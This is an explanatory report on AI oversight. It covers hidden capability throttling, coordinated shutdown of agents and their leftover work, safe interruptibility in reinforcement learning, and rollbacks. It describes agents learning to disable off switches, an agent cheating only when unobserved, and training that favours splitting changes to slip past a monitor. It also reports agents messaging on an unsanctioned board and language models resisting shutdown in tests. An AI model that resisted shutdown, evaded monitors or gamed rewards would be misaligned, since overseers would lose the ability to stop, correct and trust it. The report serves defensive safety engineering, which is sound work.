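Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden capability limit. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the limit in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that sets out its safety measures. When Fable 5 detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer with no notice to the user. But for requests about cybersecurity and biology, it showed a notice and passed the user to a less powerful model.

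Anthropic defended the limit as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. A reasonable argument for hiding such a limit is that a determined person who sees a refusal knows they have reached a boundary and can reword the request until it gets through. If the answer is weak but looks normal, they have no sign that they reached one.

But the limit also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that it would weaken help with the AI side of cancer and Alzheimer's research. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, objected to losing access to a research tool "in an under the table fashion". Others suspected a commercial motive, since Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research.

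Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A small share can still contain many mistakes. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is the kind Anthropic wants to limit, and its detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 0.02 percent of all other requests. It would then flag about three requests in 10,000, which matches the estimate, and two of the three would be harmless. Those two users could complain or switch to a substitute if they knew about the limit, although many users switching at once could overload it. If the limit were hidden, they would think the weak answer was the best the model could do.

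Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limit visible. It did not promise to remove the limit, and it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the detectors. Goldman also recalls that Anthropic quietly rolled out changes to Claude Code earlier in 2026, and developers complained that these had made it worse. Developers who don't know about such a change may spend days looking for the fault in their own code or instructions.

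### How hidden throttling misleads evaluators

An evaluator who does not know that a system is throttled will report its throttled performance as the model's own. If dangerous topics trigger the throttle, a test of dangerous abilities is especially likely to set it off. The model would then look less capable than it is, and the finding would no longer hold if someone removed the throttle or found a way around it. The developer's own staff may also have a version without the throttle, so a reassuring result from the public version would be weak evidence about the risks inside the company.

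Evaluators also look for models that deliberately fail tests of their abilities. Deliberate failure and a hidden limit set by the company both appear as unexpectedly weak work on particular subjects. An evaluator could therefore accuse a model of deception when the company limited it, or attribute actual deception to a company limit.

Hidden throttling can mislead the company too. If one team reduces reasoning effort on the same day that another installs an update, engineers may blame the update for worse answers and roll it back. The severity formula from STRATUS would not help them, because it does not measure answer quality.

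A company can prevent most of this confusion by attaching to each answer a short record of the model version, the reasoning effort and whether a capability limit applied. The record doesn't have to reveal which words triggered the limit. If disclosing that a limit exists would itself help attackers, the company can give outside evaluators the details in confidence, along with access to a version without the limit, so that they can test both versions.

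## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

When operators end an agent's process (the running program), the agent stops deciding what to do next, but anything it has already started can continue. To leave things in order, operators also have to close down the agent's unfinished work, and in an emergency they must decide whether there is time to do that before ending the process.

### What keeps going after the process ends

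Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and an engineer ends its process at 4 p.m. The table shows what it might leave behind.

| What the agent left | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| A payment order that the bank has accepted | The bank pays it |
| Reminder emails scheduled for 6 a.m. | The emails go out |
| A helper agent that checks invoices | It goes on approving them |
| A lock on the supplier list | Staff cannot correct a wrong account number |
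| A ledger entry with an amount but no supplier | The month's accounts do not add up |
| A standby copy that starts after three minutes of silence | A new agent takes over the payments |

Unlike the rest, the standby copy starts because the agent has been stopped. Engineers often build in this behavior to recover from crashes. The main program sends a regular signal, and if the signal stops, a monitoring program treats this as a crash and starts a replacement. If an engineer stops a faulty agent but forgets to disable the monitoring program, it will soon start a new agent with the same fault. An agent that can schedule tasks could also set this up itself.

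Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a design called coordinated shutdown. A controller program records all the work that each agent starts or delegates, and the permissions used for it. When someone orders a stop, the controller uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. If a task is set to start when the agent's signal ceases, the controller disables that task before stopping the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over first. Lu designed this for tests of AI systems, but agents in everyday use leave the same kinds of work behind. Lu does not measure how well the design works.

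The design depends on a complete record, so the controller should record each action before passing it on. If it recorded the action afterwards, a stop between the two steps would leave an unrecorded action. The record must also cover any work the agent delegates. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that stopping one agent is not enough when it has handed work to others, so overseers need reliable tracking of everything it delegated.

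If the record has gaps, operators can't tell which tasks belong to the faulty agent, and Lu warns that they may interrupt unrelated work as well. *AI-IRS*, a framework from Japan's AI safety institute, also warns that organisations may suspend far more than necessary if they don't understand how far an incident extends. Access keys that expire quickly offer some protection. If every helper needs a new key from the controller every ten minutes, a helper missing from the record will lose its access within ten minutes of the stop.

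### When containment sets off the damage

Security engineers knew about this kind of problem long before they had to deal with AI agents. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned that some attacks do additional damage when responders contain them. In its example, a malicious program on a hacked computer regularly sends a short signal to another machine. When a responder disconnects the computer from the network, the signals fail, which triggers the program to overwrite or encrypt everything on the hard drive.

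The 2012 guide also warned against delaying containment to watch an attacker, as some organisations do, because the attacker may use the time to break into other systems. In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*. The new edition's recommendations on response and recovery still call deliberate delay dangerous, but they leave out the warning that containment can trigger damage. They also suggest that organisations consider letting security software carry out some containment automatically.

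The omission does not necessarily mean that NIST has changed its mind. NIST's *Incident Response*, a web page about the new edition, explains that the details of responding to incidents change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for a single static publication to cover. Still, a company that follows only the new recommendations could automate disconnecting suspect machines without learning about the trap.

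Disconnecting a computer from the network leaves it running, so a malicious program that acts when a signal stops has a chance to react. Cloud operators can instead freeze the whole virtual machine, which suspends the program along with everything else on it. Freezing does not help if the program waiting for the signal is on another machine. Responders then have to disable that program first, or keep sending the signal from somewhere else until they find it.

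NIST's warning justifies searching for such triggers beforehand, but NIST gave no figures for how often containment backfires, so the warning is a poor reason to let a data theft continue. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to adapt its guidance to AI and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That part would be a sensible place to restore the warning, since agents create schedules and helpers during ordinary work.

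### A stopping sequence

If an agent has only misunderstood its task, an operator may be able to correct its instructions between two steps and let it continue. If the agent has to stop, a separate controlling program should shut it down in the order below. The agent must not be able to alter that program.

1. Refuse new actions. The controller stops passing on the agent's requests and switches off its schedules, its standby copies and anything waiting for its signal. Otherwise new work would keep appearing while the controller dealt with the old. If people depend on the service, the fallback takes over now.
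2. Withdraw permission to write and send. The agent or a helper may have another route to the same systems, so the controller cancels its passwords and access keys.
3. Finish or cancel what is in flight. A transfer that has debited one account has to credit the other or return the money.
4. Save records. Once the process ends, its working memory is gone.
5. Undo or compensate. The controller reverses unwanted changes where it can and offsets the others.
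6. Verify. An independent program checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.
7. Terminate. The agent has been unable to act since the second step, so ending its process last adds little risk, and its memory is still there if the check finds something unexplained.

The agent should lose its permissions before its work is finished, because finishing the work itself would require it to keep the access that made it dangerous. The bank can instead complete a transfer that it has accepted, and the controller can use its own permissions to release a lock or fill in a ledger entry.

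Cancelling passwords and keys matters more for an agent than for most programs. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST workshop participants pointed out that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many tools and connected services. The agent's keys may work from any of them.

Another reason to save records before terminating anything is that switching off a computer wipes the memory that holds its running processes, network connections and encryption keys. *Incident Response*, a page of course notes from Portland State University, says the most common mistake in the field is destroying evidence to stop the damage. NIST's 2012 guide recommended taking a snapshot as soon as anyone suspects an incident, before responders alter the machine by investigating it. If the controller can take a snapshot automatically without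 delaying the first two steps, it should take one at the start and add to it at the fourth step.

The verifying program does not need to understand the agent's task. Lu points out that checking whether a process is still running, or whether a boundary still holds, can be much easier than solving the problem the agent was working on. A clean result covers only what the program checked. The program should also run again after termination, in case ending the process has started something.

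### Cutting the sequence short

In Lu's design, a test must stop at once if it could affect real systems or people outside the test environment, exceeds agreed limits, or can no longer be monitored adequately. The first condition is too broad for an agent in everyday use, which affects real people all the time. Its operators could instead ask whether the agent might do serious harm before the orderly sequence finishes. If it might, they should cancel its access and end its process immediately, then clean up.

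An orderly shutdown also needs a time limit. Software that manages programs in data centres commonly signals a program to finish, then kills it if it is still running after a set period, often 30 seconds. The controller should track the time, and the agent should have no way to extend it, because an agent that could delay termination by keeping a task unfinished might do so, deliberately or not.

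Operators who stop an agent immediately still have a little time for some of the other steps. For example, if a standby copy starts after the agent has been silent for three minutes, they have those three minutes to disable the copy. The repairs that remain depend on which steps they skipped.

| Step skipped | Repair afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Refusing new actions | Find and cancel schedules, helpers and standby copies, beginning with whatever will start soonest |
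| Finishing or cancelling work in flight | Ask each outside system what it received, settle half-done transactions and release locks |
| Saving records | Piece together the agent's actions from the logs of the systems it used |
| Undoing or compensating | Check whether anyone has relied on the changes since, then reverse or offset them |
| Verifying | Run the same check before anyone uses the affected systems for new agents |

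When danger is urgent, Lu explicitly puts verification after the shutdown, so operators shouldn't delay an emergency stop to complete a checklist. Preparation can make the choice easier. Saul (2026), who heads an AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises companies to draw up a containment decision tree in advance. It should cover what they can isolate without breaking the services they run, and the consequences of doing nothing.

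### Checkpoints, repeatable operations and compensating actions

A safe point is a place between two steps where an agent can stop without leaving anything half done. If the agent saves a checkpoint at each safe point, a stop loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a stop at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average.

An agent that restarts from a checkpoint may repeat something it has already done, like the double booking mentioned earlier. Engineers deal with this by making operations safe to repeat. Setting a customer's credit limit to £500 has the same result whether the agent does it once or three times, but raising the limit by £100 does not. Engineers can make a payment safe to repeat by giving it a unique request number. Suppose the agent's process ends after it sends a £2,000 payment but before the bank replies, so the company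 doesn't know whether the bank received it. If the bank recognises request numbers, the controller can send the payment again with the same number, and the bank will make it only if it hasn't already.

The controller should create that number from the task and the step. A language model that restarts may word its request differently or generate a new number, and the bank would then treat the repeat as a second payment.

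When an action cannot be erased, the controller needs a compensating action. In database engineering, a saga is a series of steps that each have a compensating action. If a saga stops after its third step, the controller compensates for the third step, then the second, then the first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Compensating actions can also fail. If five actions each have a 95 percent chance of working, and the failures are independent, all five work only 77 percent of the time. Allowing one retry for each raises this to almost 99 percent. Retrying is safe only if doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Otherwise a retry could, for example, send a second refund.

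Compensation may also be incomplete. The company can refund a customer whose card it charged by mistake, but it can't reimburse her for an overdraft fee the charge caused unless somebody finds out about the fee. An agent should therefore leave irreversible steps until last when the order is flexible.

Experiments with AI agents suggest that people will still have a lot to sort out after a stop. In the Atomix stress test, 65 percent of tasks ended cleanly. If a company stopped 200 agents at once with the same result, 70 tasks would need human attention, which at 15 minutes each would take one person more than two working days. The real figure could be better or worse, because a stress test is not a sample of ordinary work. The STRATUS results are even less direct evidence, because STRATUS used undo to reverse failed repairs, not work that an operator had interrupted.

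### A customer-data migration stopped after step three

Suppose an agent is moving a phone company's 100,000 customer records to a new database in five steps:

1. Lock the old records so that nobody can change them during the move.
2. Copy them to the new database.
3. Connect the website to the new database.
4. Connect the billing program to the new database.
5. Delete the old database.

At midnight, operators stop the agent after the third step. The website now uses the new database, but the billing program still uses the old one. About 60 customers an hour change their address or bank card on the website, and the billing program doesn't receive the changes. The operators have three options.

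| Option | Time needed | Result | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate termination | Seconds | Website and billing use different databases | By 8 a.m., when staff arrive, billing has missed 480 changes |
| Stop at the next safe point, after step four | 10 minutes | Both use the new database, and the old one remains as a backup | The agent keeps running for ten more minutes |
| Full reversal | 40 minutes | Both use the old database | Changes made since step three are lost unless someone copies them back |

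If the operators are stopping the agent because it has gone over its budget, they should let it continue to the next safe point. But if they have discovered that it garbled thousands of addresses while copying them, continuing would send bills to the wrong homes, so they should reverse the migration.

The choice is harder if they suspect that the agent is also sending records to a stranger. Say it would send 1,000 a minute, and that a leaked record is as bad as an outdated one. Letting the agent finish step four would leak 10,000 records if the suspicion is right, while immediate termination would leave 480 outdated either way. Immediate termination is therefore better when the chance that the suspicion is right is above 4.8 percent (480/10,000). If an engineer on call could repair the mismatch within an hour, only 60 records would be outdated, and the threshold would fall to 0.6 percent.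 A company that can repair a broken migration quickly can therefore justify stopping an agent on much weaker suspicion.

This trade-off exists only because the agent has to complete step four itself. If engineers have prepared a separate program for that step, they can terminate the agent at once and run the program. Better still, they could connect the website and the billing program to the new database in a single step, so that a stop could not leave only one of them connected.

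Step five should be handled differently from the other steps because it makes full reversal impossible. The company could keep the old database for a week and require a person to approve its deletion. It would have to pay for a week of storage and accept the risk of holding a second copy of everyone's data.

### Resuming after a false stop

Some stops will turn out to be mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a means of interrupting agents needs a matching procedure for resuming them safely when analysis shows that the interruption was unwarranted. In their proposal for large markets of agents that trade and delegate tasks, authorised overseers could stop a single action or an agent's entire run. They think some automated systems may need the same power because people would react too slowly.

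They also propose automatic circuit breakers that respond in stages. The mildest measures would slow particular agents by limiting their requests or charging them more for each transaction. The most drastic would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would trigger an analysis, and full operation would resume once somebody had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

When an agent can resume safely, a false stop does less harm, so it is reasonable to stop the agent on weaker evidence. If safe resumption halved the harm from stopping in the earlier calculation, from 4 to 2, the chance of danger that justifies stopping would fall from 5 to 2.5 percent. Operators may also hesitate less if they know they can restore an agent's work in a minute than if they would lose a day of it.

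When an agent resumes after a pause, it should first read the current state of the systems it works on. In two hours, a price may have changed, or a colleague may have finished the job by hand. Lu adds that people should review any saved state before an agent uses it again, because stored instructions or altered settings could restart the behaviour that led to the stop. Tomašev and colleagues do not test their proposal, so it is unclear how much of a large network of agents could resume without errors.

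### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's first account of the July 2026 break-in, which Perez quotes, credits Hugging Face's security team and its own agents with detecting and stopping the activity. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it could not end processes on OpenAI's side or look up what else the agents had started. A coordinated shutdown had to wait four days while OpenAI traced the attack.

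Shutting down OpenAI's agents would not have removed everything they had made. According to the later investigation that Perez cites, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. A new agent with access to the board could have read the old plans and continued them. Clean-up after such an incident therefore has to include sealing off the agents' shared notes, which investigators will also want as evidence. The company that was attacked also needs to replace any passwords the intruders could have seen and check its systems for changes, because a shutdown at the developer can't do either.

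Other effects can go unnoticed for months. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The compensating action for a false tip is a correction, which is much less useful after 72 days than after an hour. He also estimates from his own tally that about half of the recent incidents in AI companies' training and testing reached an outside party, though his company sells security services.

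In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise companies to map and restrict the ways an agent's activity could relaunch or regain access, and to build mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate it. The agencies also advise companies to preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

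Mitiga's co-founder objects that these practices address AI developers and neglect the organisations their agents may harm. He has a point about clean-up in particular, because the affected organisation controls the systems that need repair, while the developer has the best record of what its agents did there. After stopping an agent, the developer should immediately send each affected organisation the part of the record that concerns it.

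## Systems that learn from being stopped

Stopping a system that learns from experience can change how it behaves weeks later. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that bring the most reward. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing for those trips. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners want the boxes fetched and nobody meant the shutdowns as a penalty.

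If a robot learns to stay indoors because it gets shut down outside, it only becomes less useful. But if it could reach its own off switch, it might learn to disable the switch to avoid being shut down.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if its own policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, however often people interrupt it. Such an agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

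They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's policy. While it lasts, a substitute policy chooses the agent's actions, such as standing still or stepping back from an edge. Let π be the agent's own policy and π′ the substitute. I is 1 when someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that a press takes effect. The agent then follows

θI × π′ + (1 − θI) × π

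Their main proofs require these conditions:

- The task has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The agent never completely stops trying every action in every situation, although its random attempts become rarer.
- The agent adjusts its estimates by smaller and smaller amounts, but not so small that it stops learning.
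- θ rises towards 1.

The condition on θ is awkward for an emergency stop because it allows the button to fail. If every press worked, the agent might never learn what happens after the point where people stop it. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and c is a positive constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, a press does nothing on the first visit, fails 10 percent of the time on the hundredth, and still fails 1 percent of the time on the ten-thousandth. With c = 0.01, only one press in 1,000 fails on the hundredth visit, but the agent may take much longer to learn about that situation. If a machine can hurt people, its developers should let the button fail only in a simulator.

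### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After every step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new target:

Q-learning's target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa's target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

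The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When someone interrupts the agent, the next action it takes is the forced one, so that action enters Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor where people sometimes stop it. Entering the corridor earns no reward. Once the robot is inside, continuing is worth 10 and a forced stop is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning estimates the value of entering at 0.9 × 10 = 9, however often people stop the robot. If they stop it half the time, half of Sarsa's targets are 9 and half are 0, so its estimate averages 4.5. If there is also a detour worth 6 where nobody stops the robot, a robot using Q-learning keeps taking the corridor, while one using Sarsa learns to take the detour.

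| Chance of a stop in the corridor | Q-learning's value | Sarsa's value | Sarsa's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9 | 9 | Corridor |
| 20% | 9 | 7.2 | Corridor |
| 40% | 9 | 5.4 | Detour |
| 50% | 9 | 4.5 | Detour |

Sarsa switches to the detour when people stop the robot more than a third of the time. The arithmetic would be the same if the detour meant breaking the stop button and then using the corridor.

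Sarsa earns more reward. When the robot is stopped half the time, the corridor brings in only 4.5 on average, so the Q-learning robot gives up an average of 1.5 per trip. A developer who compared the two algorithms by average reward would choose Sarsa, the one that avoids being stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, the algorithm calculates its target from the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one. Its value for the corridor then rises to 9, as in Q-learning. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. This result is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped.

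Scheduled stops remain an open problem. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, a robot that acts as if nobody will stop it may start an hour-long job at 1:50. Ideally, it would prepare for the stop without trying to prevent it. Until someone solves this, a separate controller that runs the stopping sequence can deal with the unfinished work.

### Experiments with an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in a tiny simulated warehouse. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point at each step. The shorter path crossed a square where an interruption held the agent until the end of the round half the time. The agent could disable the interruption by taking a longer path and pressing a button. After a million training steps, A2C had learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based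 on Q-learning, had not.

Rainbow's good result depended on the researchers recording the action the agent actually took. When the agent chose "left" and the interruption replaced this with "up", they had to record "up". If they had recorded "left", Rainbow could have learned that going left sometimes leaves it stuck, as if the corridor, rather than the interruption, were the cause.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ran the off-switch test with four algorithms. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa like the repaired one left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable it, as did an evolution strategy, which tries out many policies and builds on those that earn the most. Both versions of Sarsa learn the value of the policy the agent is currently following, so this feature, which earlier researchers had suspected was the problem, does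 not by itself explain the result. Langlois and Everitt concluded that the result depends on the exact objective an algorithm is solving for.

Ignoring overrides can also be a mistake. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they ignored the random moves just as they ignored overrides. Langlois and Everitt explain that the designer can prevent this by recording the move the agent intended. Q-learning then treats the effect of the whisky as part of the world and learns to avoid it. For a stop, the designer should record the move the agent actually made.

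A safely interruptible agent also does not learn from being stopped that it did something wrong. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen the right reward, but people often stop a system because its reward is faulty. Langlois and Everitt built a test in which an agent could cheat by exploiting a flaw to earn an extra point. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation, and aborted the real task if the agent cheated in the simulation. A Q-learning agent cheated in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept aborting the task. An agent trained with an evolution strategy learned to cheat only in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent's behaviour arguably preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious. Operators who keep stopping an agent for the same reason should therefore correct the reward.

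Another way is to train the agent on people's judgements. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned the preferences of a person who never favoured avoiding an interruption. In 100 trials after 50 queries to the person, the agent never chose to press the button that removed the interruption. But the task was very simple, and the method works only if the person can recognise an attempt to avoid being stopped.

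### Several learners at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. But he doesn't dare brake when the car behind, carrying Bob, is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, although Bob has never interrupted it. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake even though his brakes still work.

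El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions not change what an agent learns from any step. Q-learning agents meet this requirement if each one can see what all the others did and keeps exploring. Bob's car, for example, could then attribute a slow trip to Adam's braking. Agents that learn only about their own actions can fail to meet it, because the same action brings different rewards depending on whether someone has interrupted another agent.

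The proposed solution is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether any of them was interrupted. The agents then leave the interrupted steps out of their learning.

Deleting interrupted steps from the records works only if the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the step turned out. Suppose a delivery robot skids on one trip in ten, and staff stop it whenever it skids. If its developers delete every interrupted trip, no skids remain in the records, and the robot learns that the floor is safe. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories can bias learning.

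### What the theorems do not cover

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to programs that store their estimates in a table. In comments published by the NIPS machine learning conference, a peer reviewer of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper objected that most applications have too many situations for a table. They need a neural network, which can estimate values for situations that weren't in its training. El Mhamdi and colleagues themselves suspected that a network might learn too much from the situations that interruptions push the system into.

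Developers train language models mainly by having them predict text, often followed by reinforcement learning, which commonly uses policy-gradient methods. Leike and colleagues list these methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. This is a reason to test whether language models have learned to avoid being stopped, but it does not show that any particular model has.

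In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) points out another limit of Orseau and Armstrong's approach. It requires that the world the agent learns about include neither the agent itself nor the stop signals, but a language model can read about both.

Hudson proposes changing the agent's goal instead. The agent can refuse a stop without penalty, and for each route it receives the reward that route would be expected to bring if it refused. It also receives a small bonus for accepting stops. In the earlier example, with a bonus of 0.1, the corridor scores 9.1 if the agent accepts stops and 9 if it refuses them, while the detour scores at most 6.1. The agent therefore takes the corridor and lets people stop it. It receives the reward when it chooses a route, before anyone can stop it, so a stop doesn't reduce that reward. The method depends on accurate predictions of what each route would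 bring. Hudson trained agents this way only in small grid worlds, and tried the idea on language models only through instructions in their prompts.

Recent tests, including those in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), have found some language models acting against shutdown, but how often this happens in ordinary use is unknown.

Such behaviour need not come from earlier stops. Most language models do not learn while people are using them, so stopping one does not change the model. A stop can still affect the work in progress. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that models which do well under normal conditions can give worse answers after being interrupted mid-reasoning, but this is not learning. An agent that keeps notes between tasks is a partial exception, because the notes can change its behaviour even though its weights stay the same. If it notes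 that somebody stopped it after it emailed the finance department, it may avoid emailing them next time.

### Stops in training data

A stop can also affect later models if a company trains them on records of what an earlier model did. The experiments above did not test this, so the rest of this section is inference from the theorems and small simulated worlds.

Suppose a company scores each run of a coding agent 1 if the agent finished the task and 0 if it did not, then trains the next model to imitate the methods with the highest average scores.

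| Method | Tasks finished without stops | Share of runs stopped | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make the whole change openly | 90% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Make a simpler change | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Split the change into pieces too small to alert the monitor | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |

The company counts each stop as a failure of the method, which is the same calculation Sarsa makes. Training would therefore favour the method that evades the monitor, although nobody meant to reward evasion.

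Deleting every stopped run would cause the same problem as deleting the robot's skids. If operators mostly stop the agent when it is about to erase customers' files, few examples of that behavior would remain. The next model would have little chance to learn that it is a mistake, and the company would underestimate how often it happens.

It is therefore better to keep the records and label them. For each stop, the company should store the action the agent proposed, the action the system carried out, who or what ordered the stop, the reason, and which other agents the stop affected. The reason determines how to use the record.

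| Reason for the stop | Use in training |
| --- | --- |
| Maintenance or another cause unrelated to the agent's behaviour | Use the steps before the stop and give the unfinished task no score |
| False stop | Do the same, or resume from a checkpoint and score the finished task |
| Harmful action | Give the harmful action a low score, whether or not anyone stopped it |
| The agent acted against an earlier stop | Keep the record out of routine training and give it to investigators |

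Records of resistance need to be handled separately because giving visible resistance a low score might teach a model to hide it, much as the evolution strategy learned to cheat only outside the simulation.

Operators often don't learn whether a stop was justified until days later, so developers should keep the record of the stop out of training until someone has determined the reason for it. They should also store the labels separately from the model's training text, or the model may learn to predict when people will stop it.

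A company could test these suggestions cheaply by training two copies of a small model, one on raw records and one on records handled as suggested. It could then give both copies tasks where it is possible to get around the stop and count how often each one does.

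## Rolling back to an earlier version

If training or an update makes a model worse, its developer can usually restore a copy saved beforehand. The copy will not have changed, but the data, instructions and tools around it may have.

### What changes around a model

A company turns a model into a product by adding a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), tools such as a search engine, stored memory about users, and safety filters that check requests and answers. Different teams may update these additions on different days.

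Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 to three separate changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. The instruction went out alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, according to InfoQ (2026), so an engineer could easily have blamed the model and gone back to Opus 4.6. That would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic later found that the instruction lowered quality by 3 percent on both models. Anthropic removed the instruction.

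The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic's API, through which customers reach the models directly, was unaffected. The faults were therefore outside the models. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce at first. A company in that position does not know what to roll back or how far.

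According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For example, if an update starts compressing files before saving them, the old version can't read any file saved since. Even changing one number can cause a failure. Suppose servers signal each other every five seconds to show they are running, and an update lengthens the interval to ten. Servers still on the old version will treat the updated ones as dead and close the connection. This can happen during an upgrade as well as a rollback, because both versions run side by side until the change is complete.

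### Two model versions and two memory formats

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant records patients' doses. Its first version stores each dose as a number, which always means milligrams. The second version stores a number and a unit, because doctors prescribe some drugs in micrograms. The first version ignores the unit.

| Version of the assistant | Old notes (number only) | New notes (number and unit) |
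| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model, old reader | Correct | Reads 500 micrograms as 500 milligrams, a thousand times too much |
| New model, new reader | Correct, because it treats a bare number as milligrams | Correct |
| Old model, new reader | Correct | Correct |

If the hospital upgrades all its servers at once, nothing goes wrong, so a test of that upgrade would miss the danger. If it upgrades them one at a time, servers still running the old version can misread new notes until the upgrade is complete. After a rollback, every server can misread the notes the new version wrote. This is more dangerous than the assistant crashing, because staff would notice a crash. If the new version has written 300 notes a day for four days, and a tenth of them are in micrograms, the old version will misread 120 doses.

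The method in the last row of the table works because the reader is an ordinary program that fetches notes and passes them to the model, so engineers can update it without retraining anything. AWS uses a similar method, which it calls two-phase deployment. In the first phase, Prepare, engineers update every server to read both formats while still writing the old one. In the second, Activate, the servers start writing the new format. If Activate goes wrong, engineers return to the prepared version, which can read both formats.

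Engineers can safely undo either phase, but not both, because the original version can't read the new notes. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the phases, until it is confident that nobody will need the original version. It also checks that every server has received the Prepare update, since any server without it would fail once new notes appeared.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

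A server that missed an update cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock market. An old feature, Power Peg, sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of SMARS without checking whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg could not stop when an order was complete.

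In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no mark on an order) that activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

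When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag activated Power Peg, which sent orders in rapid succession. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

Rolling back was a natural response, since the trouble had begun on the new code's first day of real use. But the old code had been harmless only because no flagged orders were reaching it. Staff restored it without stopping those orders, so Power Peg now ran on the other seven servers too. If each server received an equal number of these orders, the rollback increased the share that went wrong from one in eight to all of them.

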